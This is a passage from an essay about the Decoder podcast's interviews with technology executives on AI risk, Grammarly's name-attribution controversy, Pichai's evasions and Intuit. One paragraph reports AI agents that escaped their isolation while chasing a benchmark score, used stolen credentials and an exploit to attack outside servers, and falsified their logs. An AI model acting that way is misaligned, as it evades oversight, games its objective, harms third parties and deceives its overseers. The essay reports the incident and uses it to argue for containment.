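By September 2026 the argument had moved from podcasts to national politics. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he asked the leading labs to improve their models more slowly. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's proposal, Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

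Patel had Suleyman on again five days later, in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*. In the introduction, Patel said he wanted to know which dangers were real, whether alignment was up to the task, and whether the industry needed to slow down "before it kills us all". These questions were very different from asking whether a chatbot is as good as a chief of staff. Asking them didn't commit him to the view that AGI had arrived, because software can do serious damage without being good at most things.

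In an essay published the day before the episode, Suleyman explains the first danger by describing an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents were told to score as high as they could on a benchmark. Each was supposed to be sealed off from the others. They built a message board inside an internal software repository, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and broke out onto the internet using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. They attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's own servers, looking for information that would raise their scores. They also falsified their logs.

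Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. But he explains what they did by the score they were chasing, which doesn't require any beliefs about rights. The incident therefore supports his case for containment, his term for limiting what a system can do, much better than it supports his complaint about the constitution. It also bears on Patel's question about alignment, because agents that pursue a badly chosen goal this hard need outside limits as well as better goals. In this case, the outside limits failed too.

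Suleyman told Patel in June that humanity would have to switch from inventing things as fast as possible to "thinking very carefully about what we should invent". He later told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

Patel asked what the measure was for chat, and the same question applies to the rule. A lab learns a good deal about whether a model is aligned by testing it after training, when the model has already been built. The rule makes more sense as a limit on the next model, so that a lab that can't control its current model doesn't train a bigger one. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as control, and a lab that judges its own model has billions of dollars at stake in the result.

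In his notes to the September episode, Patel also links to a Verge article on whether the slowdown was "a safety pact or a cartel". If the leading companies agree to improve their models more slowly, they reduce the risk of an accident, but they also save money and protect their lead. A company could benefit commercially even if its concern for safety is sincere. It would help to know whether the agreement restricts the leaders more than the firms trying to catch up, and whether outsiders can check that the companies are keeping to it.

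### Who can stop a release?

In November 2026, Decoder extended its question about company structure to AI safety in two episodes. In one, Helen Toner discussed whether to trust AI chief executives. The other was about whether Anthropic can put safety first as a public company.

Toner is an apt guest because she sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner lost her seat. This episode counts against Patel's 80 percent claim, because someone relying only on the org chart would have known that the board could fire Altman but would still have got the outcome wrong.

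When an AI company goes public, its new shareholders can also lose money if it delays a release. Suppose a listed company has a model ready to sell, its safety team wants three more months of testing, and a rival has just released something similar. A chief executive who waits will have to explain the missing revenue to investors at the end of the quarter. Patel could usefully adapt his question about company structure by asking AI executives who can block a release, who can fire that person, and whether anyone has ever blocked a release that the chief executive wanted.

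## How have listeners, guests and critics reacted?

Decoder's most contentious interview of early 2026 was with Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive of Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant. In August 2025 the company added a feature called Expert Review to its $12-a-month plan. It used AI to suggest edits and attributed them to real writers, including Stephen King, the journalist Kara Swisher and Patel himself, without asking or paying them. Reporters at Wired and The Verge exposed the feature in March 2026, and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action. Decoder had already booked Mehrotra to talk about AI and software, and he kept the appointment despite the controversy.

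### "How much do you think you should pay me?"

Mehrotra, once YouTube's chief product officer, now runs Superhuman, Grammarly's renamed parent company, which has about 1,500 employees and 40 million daily users. In The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* (March 2026), Patel asked his usual question about decisions. Mehrotra described a routine called Dory and Pulse, which is meant to collect people's opinions without groupthink. Patel then asked how many of the 1,500 had decided to launch Expert Review. Mehrotra said it was "probably a product manager and a couple engineers". Patel asked if it had never come up that using people's names without permission would make them mad. Mehrotra replied that users wanted feedback from people they admired, and that experts wanted a closer connection with their readers. He didn't say whether the team had used Dory and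 Pulse.

Patel asked three times what the company should pay him for having used his name, and Mehrotra offered nothing. The first time, Mehrotra said that people who publish online hope others will credit them, and that crediting someone means using their name. The second time, he said, "We should not be able to impersonate you, period. We did not." The third time, he said Patel should get paid if he built an AI agent of himself and put it on Superhuman's platform, where creators keep 70 percent of the revenue.

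Patel, a former copyright lawyer, pointed out that Angwin's lawsuit relies on New York and California laws against using people's names commercially without their consent, not on a claim of impersonation. Labelling an edit "inspired by" somebody may help against a charge of impersonation, but it doesn't mean that person consented. Mehrotra said the feature had only credited its sources, and left the rest of the legal argument for court.

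Patel and Mehrotra argued longest over what counts as attribution. Patel read out an edit that carried his name. It suggested adding "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline, advice he said he had never given in over 15 years as an editor. "You just made something up and put my name on it," he told Mehrotra, who compared the feature to a podcaster reading someone's work and drawing a conclusion from it. Patel answered that the podcaster's conclusion is clearly the podcaster's own. He suggested that Mehrotra wasn't willing to concede the difference, and Mehrotra confirmed that he wasn't.

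Mehrotra had a point that naming someone doesn't always require permission. Patel had discussed him on air the week before without asking, and journalism would be impossible if every mention needed permission. But attribution normally tells readers where an existing statement came from, and in this case there was no existing statement to attribute.

Mehrotra also apologised, called the feature bad for both users and experts, and agreed that software can't work out how someone edits from their finished articles. He conceded that the law was too low a standard and that experts should choose whether to join his platform. Patel said the company dropped the feature only after Angwin sued, but Mehrotra said it had announced the removal well before the lawsuit. Wilkins, in *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People Without Their Consent*, puts the lawsuit first, as Patel did.

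*Sloppelgängers* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, makes the sharpest criticism of these answers. It argues that Mehrotra was being candid, and that he heard a complaint about quality whenever Patel raised consent. That is slightly unfair, because Mehrotra did endorse consent for the future, though he never said the company had been wrong to use the names without asking. The difference between the two complaints will matter more as models improve, because a model that could edit convincingly in Patel's style would remove Mehrotra's objection to Expert Review but not Patel's objection about consent.

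The tool's poor quality also made the lack of consent more harmful. Angwin found that the tool, using her name, had advised replacing the factual opening of an investigative article with an invented story about a patient called Laura. She pointed out that a journalist could lose her career for doing that. The author Benjamin Dreyer gave the tool meaningless placeholder text and still got writing tips attributed to Stephen King.

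Mehrotra suggested that a writer could instead find 1,000 people to pay $100 a year each for an agent that edits the way the writer does. That would bring in $100,000 a year, or $70,000 after Superhuman's cut, from only one in 40,000 of the company's daily users. However, $100 is most of what Grammarly's own subscription costs, and Mehrotra admitted that the first successful agents probably wouldn't come from people who do distinctive creative work. He expected history teachers to do better. Patel said he was being asked to invent a new business because AI companies had taken his existing work without paying, and called that "a pretty hard sell".

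Patel connected this to an NBC News poll in which AI's net favourability was minus 20, lower than that of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. He blamed the same poor bargain that he later raised with Suleyman. Mehrotra thought people were scared for their jobs, and said most people aren't creators. The score doesn't measure people's reasons, but Mehrotra's explanation seems likelier for the general public, though Patel replied that using people's work to replace them was also a way of taking from them.

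### The letters

In Decoder's next mailbag, *How to win — or lose — Decoder*, the producers said that by the end of April this episode was the show's most popular of the year. They described the feedback as mounds of mail, most of it overwhelmingly positive. The letters are useful for their arguments, but they can't show what listeners in general thought, because the producers chose which ones to read out and people who write to a podcast aren't typical listeners.

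Many listeners praised Patel for making a chief executive uncomfortable. Patel was more generous to Mehrotra than some of his own admirers were, and in the introduction he credited Mehrotra for showing up and staying to the end. The discomfort was useful because it produced answers. When Patel repeated his question about payment, for example, he established that Superhuman would pay for future work but not for past use.

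Other listeners complained that Patel doesn't understand builders, meaning people who make and ship products. Small teams do release flawed features and learn from them, which Mehrotra called "part of the process". Many Decoder guests cite Amazon's rule that reversible decisions should be made quickly. The team was right to move fast by that rule, because the company could withdraw Expert Review at any time. But the rule doesn't account for who bears the risk of a mistake. For seven months, the feature risked the reputations of writers who didn't know they were part of it. Patel isn't hostile to disruptive products either. He named Napster and YouTube, alongside Uber, as examples that were useful enough to win the public over.

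A media trainer thought Patel's apparent anger had made Mehrotra look reasonable. That is hard to judge from a transcript, and Wilkins thought Mehrotra was the one who became indignant. Patel explained that he was asking so harshly to find out whether the company would argue that a name had never appeared or that using it was acceptable. His personal stake helped him, since few other interviewers could have said with such authority that the edit was nothing like his work. But it also let Mehrotra change the subject, and by the end Mehrotra was discussing Patel's business opportunities and offering to help build the agent.

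The last complaint was that the company got free publicity. Mehrotra described his new platform, Superhuman Go, several times, and Patel ended by inviting him to say what was coming next. Decoder guests get that publicity in return for answering Patel's questions. Patel sees the interview as a game that guests can win or lose, so the publicity may not be the kind they wanted.

The same complaint applies to any interview with an executive, and it assumes that listeners believe what they hear, which some plainly don't. The blogger Spencer Greenhalgh had left Stack Overflow's network of question-and-answer sites because it stopped him deleting his own posts. After listening to Patel interview Stack Overflow's chief executive, he wrote a post about what the executive gets wrong. One blogger is weak evidence, but the producers didn't pick him, and the interview gave him something specific to argue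 with. The stronger objection is that the interviewer can't check some guests' claims on the spot. That mattered less than usual with Mehrotra, because Patel had the edit in front of him.

### Pichai's non-answers

Google's Sundar Pichai was much harder to pin down than Mehrotra, who was open about his refusals. Patel interviewed Pichai in May 2024, the day after Google's developer conference, for The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search* (2024). Google was starting to put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results, and Patel showed him one that copied the top result nearly word for word. Pichai talked about how many searches Google handles and said that users would let the company know if the experience wasn't valuable. Patel also asked whether Google would release data to support its claims about the traffic that Overviews send to websites.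 Pichai called it a fair question but made no commitment.

The Decoder, a German AI news site unconnected with the podcast, called Patel's interview with Sundar Pichai "the most evasive interview in the history of interviews". Its article, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai just gave the most evasive interview*, lists seven exchanges and concludes that Pichai answered every question "without giving any answers". Most of the examples hold up, but Pichai did answer the question about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. He said that the problem wasn't solved and that time would tell whether it would be, which was awkward for a company about to show AI summaries to millions of people. The podcast's own notes, in The Verge's *Google's Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search and the future of the web*, described him more favorably, as wrestling with the tension.

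Listeners can learn something from a non-answer if the guest knows the answer and would gain by giving a good one. Google knows how much traffic Overviews send out. Suppose a listener thinks the data are equally likely to be favorable or embarrassing, and that Google would publish favorable data 40 percent of the time but would never publish embarrassing data. Google's silence should then raise the listener's estimate that the data are embarrassing from 50 percent to about 63 percent. The silence is useful evidence but far from proof, and the increase would be smaller if Google had other reasons for secrecy, such as lawsuits or competitors.

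Pichai's reply about the copied summary was more revealing than his silence about data. He offered users' satisfaction as the test, which suggested that Google wasn't measuring the harm Patel had asked about. Users may be happy with a copied answer because the harm falls on the website that wrote it, which loses the visit.

People remember some non-answers. In 2023 Patel asked Chris Best, chief executive of the newsletter company Substack, specific questions about what it would and wouldn't remove from its site. The following January, in Stanford Law School's *Casey Newton On His Holiday Reading List*, the host Evelyn Douek was still citing Best's poor answers as part of the history of Substack's moderation troubles. Pichai's non-answers are easier to miss. A distracted listener will probably notice a chief executive who refuses to say whether he'd remove a racist post, but may not notice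 one who responds to a question about copying with a remark about scale, which is why The Decoder's list was useful.

PPC Land described Pichai's May 2026 interview, by its count his fifth in a row after the conference, as one of his more candid public appearances in recent years. Patel's repeated questioning may be part of the reason, though by then it was also harder to deny that publishers were losing traffic.

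### Too soft, then too critical

Listeners who wrote to the show about AI at first complained that Patel was too soft on the companies. From early 2026 he also heard that he was too critical. Complaints from both sides could mean that he has the balance about right, that he is soft in interviews and harsh in his own commentary, or that the audience has changed.

His commentary did become more prominent. In April 2026 he published an essay on what he calls "software brain" and also delivered it to camera as an episode without a guest. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called it terrific. The passage Gruber (2026) quoted includes polling detail that Patel left out when he argued with Suleyman in June. In the NBC poll, nearly two thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the previous month. A Quinnipiac poll found that more than 80 percent of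 people were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and that over half expected it to do more harm than good. Those figures are better evidence for his claim that use and dislike go together than anything he said to Suleyman.

Patel defended these monologues in the September 2026 mailbag, excerpted in *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast* (Roush, 2026). "They're just essays," he said. Ten years earlier he would have written them as columns, but he thinks a written column no longer has much impact and that "you have to stare at the camera and do it". He still sees himself as a writer whose job is to turn reporting and conversations into ideas people can argue with.

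This is a reasonable defence of the format. An essay lets Patel state his case in full and lets guests and listeners know in advance where he stands. The disadvantage is that nobody can interrupt him. He said he wrote the April essay because the excitement about AI ignored how hard it is to verify AI's work in any field except software, then added, "That's getting a little blurry now." Suleyman had made much the same objection directly to him in June.

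### Why guests come

Patel says executives agree to these interviews because they want validation from outside the company. A chief executive can talk for as long as he likes on the company's own channel, but getting through that won't impress anyone. Doing well on Decoder matters to customers, investors and staff because the guest could have done badly.

Some guests try to change the interview afterwards, as Intuit did when it asked The Verge to delete part of an episode. In October 2024 Patel asked Sasan Goodarzi, Intuit's chief executive, about the company's lobbying to protect its tax software, TurboTax, from free alternatives. Goodarzi denied that Intuit lobbies against free filing and said it spent "a couple of million dollars fighting for simplified taxes". Roush (2024), in *Intuit asked The Verge to delete part of a podcast*, quotes Patel's figure of nearly $3.8 million for Intuit's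 lobbying in 2023. The amounts aren't very far apart, so the two mainly disagreed about what the money was for. Patel could also draw on Intuit's record, including its 2022 agreement to pay $141 million for steering low-income customers from free filing to paid products (Gruber, 2024).

Intuit's chief communications officer then demanded that the show delete part of the exchange, according to The Verge's *Intuit asked us to delete part of this Decoder episode*. He wanted to cut whatever "takes away from the conversation", such as raised voices. Decoder doesn't let guests alter interviews, so it refused and, according to Slashdot's *Intuit Seeks To Scrub CEO Comments on Tax Lobbying From Tech Podcast*, played the disputed part at the start of the episode. Patel wrote of the argument that "we have exchanges like this all the time". If Intuit had said nothing, the argument would probably have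 been a few tense minutes in the middle of a long interview about business software.

Executives can avoid a bad interview by not appearing on Decoder. In April 2026 Patel was still trying to book Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Neither was a guest in November, when The Verge (2026) listed an episode about each of their companies, though the list doesn't rule out an appearance over the summer. In the OpenAI episode, former board member Helen Toner told Patel that we are in big trouble if our hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. In the Anthropic episode, he interviewed Hayden Field, The Verge's own AI reporter.

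Altman was still doing some podcasts. In late October he had a beer with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the Cheeky Pint episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). The setting was friendlier, but he still discussed sandboxing, which means sealing a model off from other systems while it runs, as an unsolved safety problem for models with superhuman abilities.
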